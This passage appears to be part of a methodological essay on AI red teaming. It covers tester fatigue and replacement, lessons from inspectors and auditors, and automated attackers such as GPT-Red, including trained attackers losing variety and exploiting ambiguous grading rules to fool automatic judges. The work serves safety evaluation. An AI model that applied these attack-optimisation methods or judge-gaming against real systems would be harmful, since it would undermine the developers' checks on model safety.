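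The need for expert knowledge also favours fewer people with more hours each, though less strongly than it may seem. Mäntylä and Itkonen cite a study in which three novices found as many usability problems as one specialist. In another, one usability expert found 40% of the problems and one expert in the users' line of work found 25%, but five experts in that line of work together found 55%. More novices can make up for a lack of skill only when each has some chance of noticing the problem. Fifty people who know no chemistry may all accept the same dangerous mistake in a laboratory procedure. If only three chemists are available, the organiser can add expert testing only by giving them more hours.

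Many models have both kinds of failure, so an organiser with 100 tester-hours could have 30 people test for two hours each, then four people test for ten hours each. The short sessions would produce a list of weaknesses and odd replies, and the four people could follow up the most promising ones. The best division is unknown, but the organiser can adjust it during testing by comparing how many new failure types each additional hour brings, counting the hours judges spend on the reports as well as the testers' hours.

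## When does it pay to replace a tester?

Replacing a tester is worthwhile when they are likely to find fewer new failure types in the next hour than a newcomer would average per hour, including start-up time. If the tester is finding fewer only because few are left to find, a newcomer with the same skills would do no better, and the start-up time would be wasted. There seems to be no experiment on replacing testers in AI red teaming. The closest evidence comes from medical-device inspections, where recalls were more common after repeat visits by the same investigator, and from financial auditing, where studies disagree.

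### The replacement rule

Suppose each tester spends one unproductive hour reading instructions and trying out the model, finds four new types of failure in the next hour, and then finds 20% fewer each hour than in the hour before. Assume for now that newcomers never repeat what their predecessors found. The last two columns of the table show total finds divided by all hours worked, including the start-up hour.

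| Productive hours | New types in the latest hour | Total | Average, one start-up hour | Average, three start-up hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 7.20 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 9.76 | 2.44 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 11.81 | 2.36 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 13.45 | 2.24 | 1.68 |
| 6 | 1.31 | 14.76 | 2.11 | 1.64 |
| 7 | 1.05 | 15.81 | 1.98 | 1.58 |

With one start-up hour, a tester's average peaks after three productive hours, at 2.44 new types per hour of work, including start-up. A fourth productive hour would add only 2.05, so the organiser should replace the tester after the third with a newcomer, who would average 2.44 over the same period. With three start-up hours, each replacement takes longer to become productive, so the tester should stay for a fourth productive hour, which gives the best average, 1.69.

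In general, if *G*(*T*) is the expected number of new types after *T* productive hours and *s* is the start-up time, the best length of stay is the *T* that maximises

*G*(*T*) / (*s* + *T*)

Biologists use the same calculation to predict when an animal should leave a patch of food, with travel time to the next patch in place of start-up time.

The timing doesn't have to be exact. Keeping each tester an hour too long lowers the average from 2.44 to 2.36, or about 3%. With three start-up hours, any stay from three to seven productive hours gives at least 93% of the best average. The start-up time matters more, and it depends on the target. In the 2025 contest, half of the successful players broke their first target within about 19 minutes, but a harder system could take far longer to learn.

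### How duplicates change the answer

If half of a newcomer's finds are already on the team's list, the best average for newcomers falls from 2.44 to 1.22 new types an hour. The first tester still finds 1.31 new types in the sixth productive hour but would find only 1.05 in the seventh, so the first replacement should come after six productive hours instead of three.

Even this is too favourable to the newcomer, because the share of duplicates grows while the first tester carries on. If the whole decline comes from depletion, replacing the tester never helps. One tester working eight hours finds 15.8 failure types. Two testers working four hours each, one after the other, find 19.5 if the decline is specific to the tester and their finds don't overlap. If the decline comes entirely from depletion, they find 14.8, because the second tester loses an hour to start-up and then continues down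 the first tester's curve.

The earlier comparison of fresh and familiar testers can distinguish these cases. After three productive hours, the first tester's rate has fallen to 51% of its starting level. If depletion explains the whole fall, an equally skilled newcomer will find four failure types in their first productive hour, about two of them new to the team. If more than three are new, most of the fall was due to the first tester's tiredness, habits or blind spots, and the replacement was worthwhile.

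### When looking one hour ahead goes wrong

The example assumes that a tester's rate falls steadily from the first productive hour, but in the earlier example about round length, the rate doubles after three hours. An organiser who compared such a tester's next hour with a newcomer's long-run average would replace every tester during the slow start, before their rates improved. The rule is unsuitable for rare failures that take days to produce for the same reason. The tester who spent 30 hours on the one serious failure in Anthropic's production system would have looked unproductive for almost all of that time.

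Testers also differ in ability, so a single schedule for everyone would remove the best ones too early. A tester who finds twice as many types as in the table should stay for six productive hours if the likely replacement is an average newcomer, because they still find 2.62 new types in the sixth hour. A tester who finds half as many should leave almost at once.

One hour's count is a poor guide to a tester's ability. If testers find failures at random, someone expected to find 3.2 in an hour will find one or none about 17% of the time. An organiser who replaces testers after a bad hour will also tend to see the replacements do better, even if they are no more able, because a bad hour is often partly bad luck. It is safer to estimate the curve from many testers' records and compare an individual with it over several hours.

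The rule also assumes that plenty of testing time remains. Suppose start-up takes three hours and the current tester has worked four productive hours. With four hours left, the current tester can expect to find 4.8 more types and a newcomer four. With five hours left, the current tester can expect 5.5 and a newcomer 7.2, so the newcomer becomes the better choice, provided their finds don't overlap with the first tester's.

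### A break, another area, another model or another person

Rotation means replacing testers, or moving them to another model or failure area, on a schedule. These changes, and an ordinary break, address different causes of a falling discovery rate:

| Change | Effect on fatigue | Effect on fixation | Effect on depletion | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break | Reverses it | Probably small | None | Delay |
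| New failure area, same model | Probably small | Helps if the old approach fails there | Gives the tester a fresh supply of failures | Learning the new area |
| New model, same tester | Probably small | Helps if the old approach fails there | Gives a fresh supply, but in the other model | Loss of familiarity with the model |
| New person, same model and area | Brings in someone rested | Brings in different habits | None, except for failures the first tester would never find | Start-up time and loss of familiarity |

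A break is the best remedy for fatigue because the tester keeps what they have learned. If the decline in the example were entirely due to fatigue and a night's sleep reversed it, one person working three productive hours a day for three days would find 29.3 types in ten hours, including one start-up hour. That is 2.93 an hour, compared with 2.44 if a new person started each day.

A tester who switches to a new failure area still knows the model but may overlook its new weaknesses out of habit, as the contest participant kept using a single template. A new area or model breaks a habit only if the old approach stops working there. A new tester is more likely to try a different approach, which is partly why bug bounty programmes rely on newcomers.

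If an organiser doesn't know why a tester's discovery rate has fallen, it makes sense to try rest first, since it's the easiest remedy. If the rate recovers after a night's rest, the tester was probably tired. If it doesn't, the organiser can move the tester to another area, give the original area to a newcomer for a few hours, and count how many of the newcomer's finds are duplicates.

Neither Microsoft's nor OpenAI's published guidance sets an interval for replacing testers or offers data on whether switching them raises the discovery rate. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* advises organisers of several rounds to decide whether to switch testers between types of harm each round, to get varied perspectives and keep testers creative. It also recommends allowing time for testers to learn the instructions for their new area. OpenAI chooses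 a group to suit the goals of each campaign, and its testers may work with several versions of a model during the campaign.

Distress is a reason to move a tester who is still finding many failures. Pendse and colleagues describe a survey of 188 content moderators in which more frequent exposure to distressing material was associated with more lasting distress. Moving a tester from violent material to factual errors would reduce that person's exposure. But if someone else takes over the violent material, rotation spreads the exposure among more people without reducing the total.

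### Inspectors who return to the same plant

Factory inspectors, like testers, look for problems in something they may have examined before. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) studied 4,767 inspections of medical device plants, conducted over seven years under US Food and Drug Administration rules, and 2,863 product recalls. The recall rate was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant, and 57% higher after the third, than after the first.

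The inspection's result also became a worse predictor of later recalls. In the model that used all the data, recalls were about 27% less frequent after a clean inspection than after one that led to official action. Each further visit by the same investigator narrowed this gap, and the fitted coefficients imply that two would close it.

Ball and colleagues found no clear link between a plant's recent recalls and the investigator's experience of that plant, which is some evidence that the agency was not sending the same investigators back to the most troubled plants. The increase was almost the same when they compared each investigator's visits only with that person's other visits, so weaker investigators making more repeat visits does not seem to explain it. However, plants whose products needed the strictest form of approval tended to have investigators who knew them better. The statistical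 model adjusts for this, but it may miss other differences in risk. The figure for third visits is less certain than the one for second visits because there were only 171 third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits.

The harm seemed to come from consecutive visits. Each additional consecutive inspection by the same investigator was associated with a recall rate about 22% higher, while returning after someone else had inspected the plant was associated with a rate about 40% lower. Knowing the plant may therefore be useful as long as someone else inspects it between visits. But the other investigator may have got problems fixed, and the returning one had probably been away for longer, and either could explain the lower rate. A developer could try having testers leave a model and return after others have tested it.

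It is unclear whether investigators found fewer problems on repeat visits, because Ball and colleagues measured recalls, not what each investigator missed. Experience at a plant had no detectable effect on the odds that an inspection would lead to official action, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly an 18% fall to a 27% rise in those odds per visit. Recalls are also an ambiguous measure, because an investigator who knows a plant well might persuade its managers to recall a faulty product.

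Social ties are the biggest difference between inspecting a plant and red teaming a model. An investigator gets to know a plant's managers and may find it awkward to criticise them. Someone who approved a process last time may have to admit a mistake to fault it now. Testers have no such relationship with a model, and they usually get credit for finding a new failure. But an employee may hesitate to report an embarrassing failure in a colleague's work, and so may an outside contractor who wants the developer to hire them again. Rotating testers would help with these problems even if familiarity with the model itself did no harm.

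Fatigue is unlikely to explain the inspection results, because the inspections were separate visits rather than successive hours of one session. For the same reason, the results can't be used to choose between a three-hour and a six-hour shift.

### What auditors gain and lose

An audit partner leads the team that checks a company's accounts. Some countries make partners hand over a client after a fixed number of years, which lets researchers study changes of partner that did not result from poor work.

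*Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses Chinese records of audit adjustments, which are corrections to a client's accounts before publication. These are much closer to a tester's finds than recalls are. The results suggest that audits were better in the years just before and after a mandatory change of partner. A new partner may bring a fresh perspective, while the departing one has reason to be careful because a colleague will soon review the work. A tester who knew that someone else would reread their transcripts might also check outputs more carefully.

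The evidence from the United States is less favourable to rotation. In *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) examined more than 3,300 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014, with 3,852 changes of partner, 62% of them required by a five-year limit. On average, they found no decline in quality as partners approached the limit and little benefit from bringing in a new one. The one exception was that clients announced more restatements, or corrections to published accounts, in the first two years after a change. Gipper and colleagues argue that strict oversight and the threat of lawsuits may already keep American partners careful, and that five years may be too short for quality to fall much.

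The new partners needed more time to achieve similar quality. Total audit hours jumped in a partner's first year, then fell back, and less experienced partners had the steepest learning curve. Under the replacement rule, the change adds extra hours at the start with no clear gain in finds per hour. Audit fees, by contrast, fell after a change of partner and rose later. An auditor's client can use the change to bargain over the price, but a developer that moves its own testers has no price to bargain over.

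Gipper and colleagues also show why simply comparing replaced and unreplaced people would mislead. About 38% of partner changes within a firm came before the five-year limit. Early changes without an obvious reason, such as retirement or promotion, were more likely after a financial restatement or a bad report from the audit regulator. Audit firms therefore seem to have sometimes replaced partners because something had already gone wrong. If red-team organisers replace testers who are struggling, their records will have the same problem. They would need to replace some testers at random to learn what effect replacement has.

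A planned departure can also weaken the incentive to learn. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, studied Italy, where a client must change audit partner after seven years and audit firm after nine, so one partner might serve for seven years and the next for only two. Audits were worse when the partner had the shorter term. Mazza and colleagues had predicted this because a partner who will soon leave gains less from getting to know the client. A tester assigned to a model for one afternoon may also see little benefit in getting to know it, and so try only attacks that worked elsewhere.

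### Replacing one tester or the whole team

In the worked example, replacing four testers on the same day gives the same average as replacing one a day for four days, because each tester spends one hour on start-up and three hours finding failures either way. Staggered replacement can do better only if the people who stay help newcomers learn faster, and it can do worse if they also pass on their habits.

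Auditing offers some evidence on this because in some places two partners sign each audit, and they can leave together or at different times. In *Staggered Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2022), staggered changes were associated with more audit adjustments and fewer later restatements than simultaneous ones. *The Effects of Staggered and Simultaneous Audit Partner Rotations on Audit Quality* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also compared both with audits where neither partner changed. It found strong evidence that quality was lower after simultaneous changes, but only partial evidence that it was higher after staggered ones. The difference was mostly in the first year and was smaller when a newcomer already knew the client's industry.

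The American study complicates this conclusion. When a new lead partner arrived along with a new review partner or senior manager, clients were more likely to restate their accounts, and auditors were more likely to report weaknesses in the client's financial controls. Gipper and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of a fresh look, since a new team may find its predecessors' errors, but Chang and colleagues treat restatements as a sign of poor auditing. Both interpretations are reasonable, and which one is right depends on whether the new team made the error or found it.

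Changing the whole audit firm had the most mixed results. New firms were more likely to report weak controls, but the regulator was also more likely to find fault with their audits. Newcomers may have noticed old problems while missing others through inexperience. Firm changes were rare and often followed trouble at the client, so they may not have caused these differences.

For red teaming, replacing testers gradually seems the better default when a model takes hours to learn and a colleague can answer newcomers' questions. Replacing the whole team at once makes more sense when the organiser suspects that all its members miss the same kinds of failure. The organiser could still keep one former member available to explain technical problems without suggesting attacks.

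### Handover notes

Notes from a predecessor can make an earlier replacement worthwhile. If they reduce start-up time from three hours to one, the best average in the worked example rises from 1.69 to 2.44 new failure types an hour. If the predecessor also spends an hour writing them, each replacement takes two hours in total and the best average is 1.97. The notes would still be worthwhile unless they reduced the newcomer's new finds by more than about 14%.

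That could happen if the notes led newcomers to repeat old approaches. In the water-jar experiment, far fewer students used the short method after a single practice problem. A detailed account of a successful attack could have a similar effect, although reading about a method is different from practising it.

Auditors can also transfer knowledge by having the next partner shadow the current one before taking over, as may happen with large clients. Gipper and colleagues found that total partner hours with these clients were relatively high in the outgoing partner's final year. In the first year after the change, the lead partner's hours jumped with smaller clients but not with large ones. With large clients, the learning seems to have happened before the handover. Shadowing can pass on knowledge that is hard to write down, but it also exposes the newcomer to the predecessor's methods for longer.

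Microsoft recommends a shared file where testers can read one another's examples to get ideas and avoid duplicates. It also suggests turning the findings of an open-ended first round into a list of harms to guide later rounds. Such a list passes the first group's findings on to later testers, but those who follow it too closely may look only for the same harms. Microsoft also tells organisers to keep looking for new harms, which should reduce this risk.

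Handover notes could come in two parts. On arrival, the newcomer would get technical instructions, examples of the model's normal behaviour and the list of known failure types. After a few hours of independent testing, they would also get the predecessor's methods, including promising attacks that had not yet worked. This would save much of the start-up time while letting the newcomer try their own ideas first. To test whether the delay helps, an organiser could randomly give some newcomers both parts at once and count the new failure types each group added over the next two days. A count after only a few hours would favour the group given both parts at once, since known methods bring quick successes.

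## Do automated testers avoid fatigue and narrowing?

An automated tester doesn't tire, but training can narrow its search. In a November 2026 experiment, the spread among an attacking model's attacks fell by 37% to 39% while its success rate rose. Automated testers have succeeded more often than people in several comparisons. Most of these comparisons count broken targets, so they provide little evidence about whether people or automated testers find more new types of failure.

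### How an automated tester works

An automated tester is usually a language model that writes an attempt and sends it to the target model. A judge, often a third model, then scores the reply. The tester can learn from earlier attempts by keeping them and their results in memory while it writes the next one. Its developer can also train it with reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write attempts like those that succeeded.

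GPT-Red, which OpenAI built for internal use, sends a draft attack to the target, reads the response and revises the draft before submitting a final version (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). In an experiment with another attacking model, repeated revision succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts. In a separate test, GPT-Red worked through ten data-theft tasks in an order it chose and applied lessons from earlier tasks to later ones. GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI trained it from, made similar progress on the easy tasks but stalled on the harder ones.

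Rewarding an automated tester only for success encourages it to repeat itself. Suppose it writes 16 attempts at the same request and four succeed. One common training method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The four successes get the same score whether they use four different approaches or are nearly identical.

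### Three runs that lost variety

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported that training an attacker and a target together tends to reduce the variety of attacks. Chris Tava of Microsoft tried to reproduce this in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, using two small open models and rewarding only successful attacks. In each of three runs, Tava updated the attacker 24 times and, after every second update, trained the target to refuse attacks that had worked.

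To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 requests it had not been trained on. Another model turned each attack into a list of numbers that placed texts with similar meanings close together. Tava averaged the distance between attacks on the same request and divided it by the same average for the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as the untrained attacker's, and 0.75 means the average distance is a quarter smaller.

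| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread early in training | 1.41 (update 1) | 1.66 (update 2) | 1.01 (at the start) |
| Spread after 8 updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Spread after 16 updates | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Spread after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Requests on which the first attack succeeded, before and after training | 4%, 85% | 0%, 58% | 0%, 77% |

In two runs, the attacks became more varied at first. The untrained attacker nearly always failed, so early training may have pushed it away from its usual approach before it settled on a more successful one. Someone who checked only the first few updates would have concluded that training widened the search.

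Tava chose when to stop partly because of budget, but did so after seeing the results at update 22, when the whole confidence interval was below 0.75 in every run. The measure also fluctuates, rising from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates in the first run, so stopping at a low point could exaggerate the loss of variety. The loss itself is much less doubtful than its size, because at the last checkpoint attacks had become less varied on at least 22 of the 25 requests that Tava could compare.

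Some of the loss may come from the attacks getting longer, as their length roughly doubled in two runs. Even before training, longer attacks on the same request tended to be closer together on this measure. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was only 28% to 32%.

A smaller spread does not necessarily mean fewer kinds of attack. In the first run, one broad approach accounted for 79% of successes by the end. In the third, four approaches each accounted for at least 17%, yet the spread fell just as much. Near-copies also remained a minority, at 13% to 21% of pairs. Tava did not count how many types of failure the attacks exposed, so the discovery rate could have fallen by more or less than the spread.

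### Where the narrowing comes from

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compares three follow-up runs. One repeated the earlier procedure, one left the target unchanged, and one halved the attacker's learning rate so that each update changed the attacker less.

| | Target retrained | Target unchanged | Target retrained, lower learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
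| Spread after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Spread after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Attacks that succeeded after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacks narrowed sooner against the unchanged target but ended with about the same spread, so retraining the target seems to delay narrowing without preventing it. However, there was only one run of each kind, and chance differences can be large. The first two runs had identical settings for the first two updates, yet by then their spreads were already 0.915 and 1.074.

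Tava then compared each attack with the previous batch of attacks on the same request. During the first 12 updates, an attack whose closest match had succeeded was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than one whose closest match had failed. The advantage was about as large against the unchanged target. In the three original runs, successful attacks were also more similar to one another than attacks in general were, at all 72 updates. Rewarding success therefore favours attacks that are already less varied than the full set.

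By the end of training, at least 80% of the attacks on the unchanged target began with the same four words. Over the last six updates, these attacks succeeded about 60% of the time. Training had almost eliminated attacks with other openings, though they worked nearly as well, succeeding 47% of the time.

This explanation of the narrowing is plausible, but Tava does not prove it. A direct test would be to change the reward and check whether the attacks stayed varied. A single automated judge also scored every attack, so attacks that resembled earlier successful ones may have scored higher partly because they suited that judge.

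The pattern resembles human fixation, but it is not evidence about people. The water-jar students failed to notice a method they could easily have used, whereas training had made the attacker less likely to write the alternatives. Rest doesn't help a narrowed model, but its developer can reload an earlier version without the start-up time a new person needs. Restarting may bring some variety, since the three original runs ended with different mixes of approaches, but every copy starts with the same gaps in its knowledge.

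### Rewarding variety

Developers can also require variety directly. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that discards attempts too similar to earlier ones. It found 47 distinct flaws in an open OpenAI model, covering all six categories the researchers had chosen, and 12 previously unknown attack patterns. Without the diversity rule, it found 39 flaws in four categories and six previously unknown patterns.

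A bonus for variety during training is less dependable. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), it made successful attacks more varied and raised the success rate on types of tasks outside the training data, but slightly lowered it on familiar ones. With some settings, training collapsed and the attacker almost stopped succeeding. The novelty bonus for human testers, described earlier, also lowered harassment scores, though probably for different reasons.

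Varying the targets may also reduce narrowing. In OpenAI's early experiments, an attacker trained against a single target often ended up with a narrow class of attacks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that training against many targets encouraged the attacker to search for weaknesses particular to each one. They trained an attacker against nine models, then tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. Many did not transfer well. A human tester who works with several models might benefit similarly, but this experiment doesn't show that.

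### Do machines succeed more often than people?

Records from the public practice site Crucible seem to favour automation, but the advantage could come entirely from making more attempts. Mulla and colleagues found that users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used any automation, compared with 47.6% of those they attempted entirely by hand. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual sessions averaged eight. If every attempt had a 1 in 500 chance of success, eight attempts would succeed at least once 1.6% of the time, while 472 would do so 61% of the time.

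Mulla and colleagues may also have widened the gap by initially labelling any session with ten or fewer requests as manual, so someone who gave up after three tries counted as a manual failure. People who write programs to attack a challenge may also be more skilled or determined than average. But people often turn to automation because a challenge is hard, which would make automation look less effective than it is.

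Mulla and colleagues recommend that people supply ideas and machines explore them systematically. This is sensible, but their data don't clearly support it. Purely automated approaches succeeded 76.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for approaches that mixed automated and manual sessions. The mixed approaches may have done worse because people tried both methods on the challenges they found hardest.

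Manual solutions were often faster than automated ones, with a median time of 1.5 minutes against 11.6. Mulla and colleagues describe this as 5.2 times faster, although the medians imply nearly eight times. Selection explains at least part of the difference, because testers have little reason to write a program for a challenge they can quickly solve by hand.

GPT-Red had a much larger lead over people, succeeding in 84% of scenarios from the 2025 prompt-injection contest compared with their 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026). The target was GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and considerably better when it could test and revise its attacks. GPT-Red's advantage therefore comes partly from practising on the target before submitting anything.

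Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues caution that this result does not mean GPT-Red is better than people everywhere, since people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed. The test used existing scenarios, so it did not measure the ability to come up with new ones. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, long conversations and requests for prohibited content. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside testers alongside it.

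The human average can also be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out that open contests attract many beginners and people who submit attempts in bulk, and that both groups lower the average. An organiser choosing between a machine and three skilled professionals would learn more by comparing the machine with those professionals than with the contest average.

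### Do higher success rates mean more new failures?

A method's success rate depends on how many tries it gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise studies that compare one method's best result from hundreds of tries with another method's single try. They also sent 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with a setting that made its replies more random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests, compared with 31% in an earlier study that took one reply per request.

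Even a fair success rate does not measure how well a tester finds new failures. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) tested AI systems that repeatedly tried to break into the same software. One succeeded in 85% of runs. Another succeeded in 56%, but followed 98 different paths in 100 runs. The second may be better for finding new weaknesses, even though the first is better for confirming a known one.

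Wei and colleagues counted distinct failures, which few studies do. Their system found 47, while three human experts found 12 with the same number of queries. The system's lead per hour was probably larger, since it could process about 120 attempts a minute, but this leaves out the time experts spent confirming its findings. Three people are also a small sample, and the system was meant to cover the same six categories that the researchers used to score it.

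The system still found few additional flaws when it was allowed more prompts. It found 47 with a limit of 1,000 prompts, 49 with a limit of 2,000 and 52 with no limit. Its attacks remained about equally varied, so narrowing is unlikely to explain the small gains. It had probably found most of the flaws that its methods could reach and its detector could recognise.

Automated testers can nevertheless discover new types of failure. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that was new to OpenAI and succeeded at least 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Other researchers found it independently at about the same time. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. That rate could be low partly because GPT-Red is out of date, as can happen with returning human testers, so trying a different automated tester would be a useful check.

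### What people can still contribute

A person's familiarity may be most useful for telling an AI agent where to look. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), an agent missed some flaws that professionals had found. The researchers then asked it to look for four of them, with hints ranging from detailed guidance to just the name of the affected machine. It found all four at least once. The agent could exploit the flaws but had not recognised the patterns that pointed to them.

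The annotators made this kind of observation when they noticed that a question-answering model gave overly short answers. An automated tester could have tried their idea on thousands of questions. People can also notice failures that nobody has told the judge to look for. The DEF CON participant who asked for legal advice found a problem by reading the model's documentation in an unexpected way, which a tester with a fixed list of goals might never have done.

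Automated testers are better suited than people to repeating old attacks after a model update and checking how far a known weakness extends. Neither task benefits much from a person's familiarity with the model, and people can easily tire or fall into habits while doing them. Automating these tasks would leave human testers more time to explore.

Machine suggestions seem to need human work before they become useful. In the small study by Deng and colleagues, one participant described four imaginary users, edited the resulting prompts nine times and succeeded four times. The participant who described the most users made only three edits and never succeeded. A comparison of two people is weak evidence, but it favors developing a few promising suggestions over generating many more.

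Of 15 red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 had high hopes for automation but did not rely on the tools available. Newer systems such as GPT-Red may change that, but someone still has to check what they find.

### Who reads the findings?

Automated testing can shift testers' work to checking a long list of findings. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), an automated tester reported 26 findings in three minutes, but only five were real attacks, all of the same type. Three simpler one-minute runs produced seven findings, which took less work to check. Three of those were real attacks, and they covered two types.

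False alarms can outnumber real failures when real failures are rare. Suppose an automated tester makes 10,000 attempts and 1% succeed. A judge that catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless replies will produce 90 correct reports and 198 false ones. Checking all 288 at ten minutes each takes 48 hours. Training the tester can make this worse by rewarding attempts that fool the judge. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that their attackers often exploited ambiguous rules, so that an automatic grader counted a harmless reply as a violation.

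Checking every item in such a queue is tedious, much like the vigilance tasks described earlier, but skipping the checks is risky. In the study of cybersecurity professionals, the weaker participants missed opportunities because they relied too heavily on automated tools without validating the results.

Organisers could shorten the queue by grouping similar reports. If the 288 reports fell into 20 groups, reading two from each would take less than seven hours. Reviewers should then read more from any group whose two examples look different from each other, since it may contain more than one type of failure.

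The organiser should also read some replies that the judge did not flag, because a new type of failure may not match the judge's criteria. If a random sample of 300 unflagged replies contains no failures, the organiser can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all unflagged replies are failures. There could still be nearly 100 failures among the 9,712 unflagged replies in this example.

Testers could alternate between reviewing and following up odd replies themselves. This would break up the reviewing and keep their knowledge of the model current, but there seems to be no experiment on whether it helps them find more failures. An organiser could test it by comparing mixed shifts with review-only shifts, counting confirmed new failure types per hour of human work.
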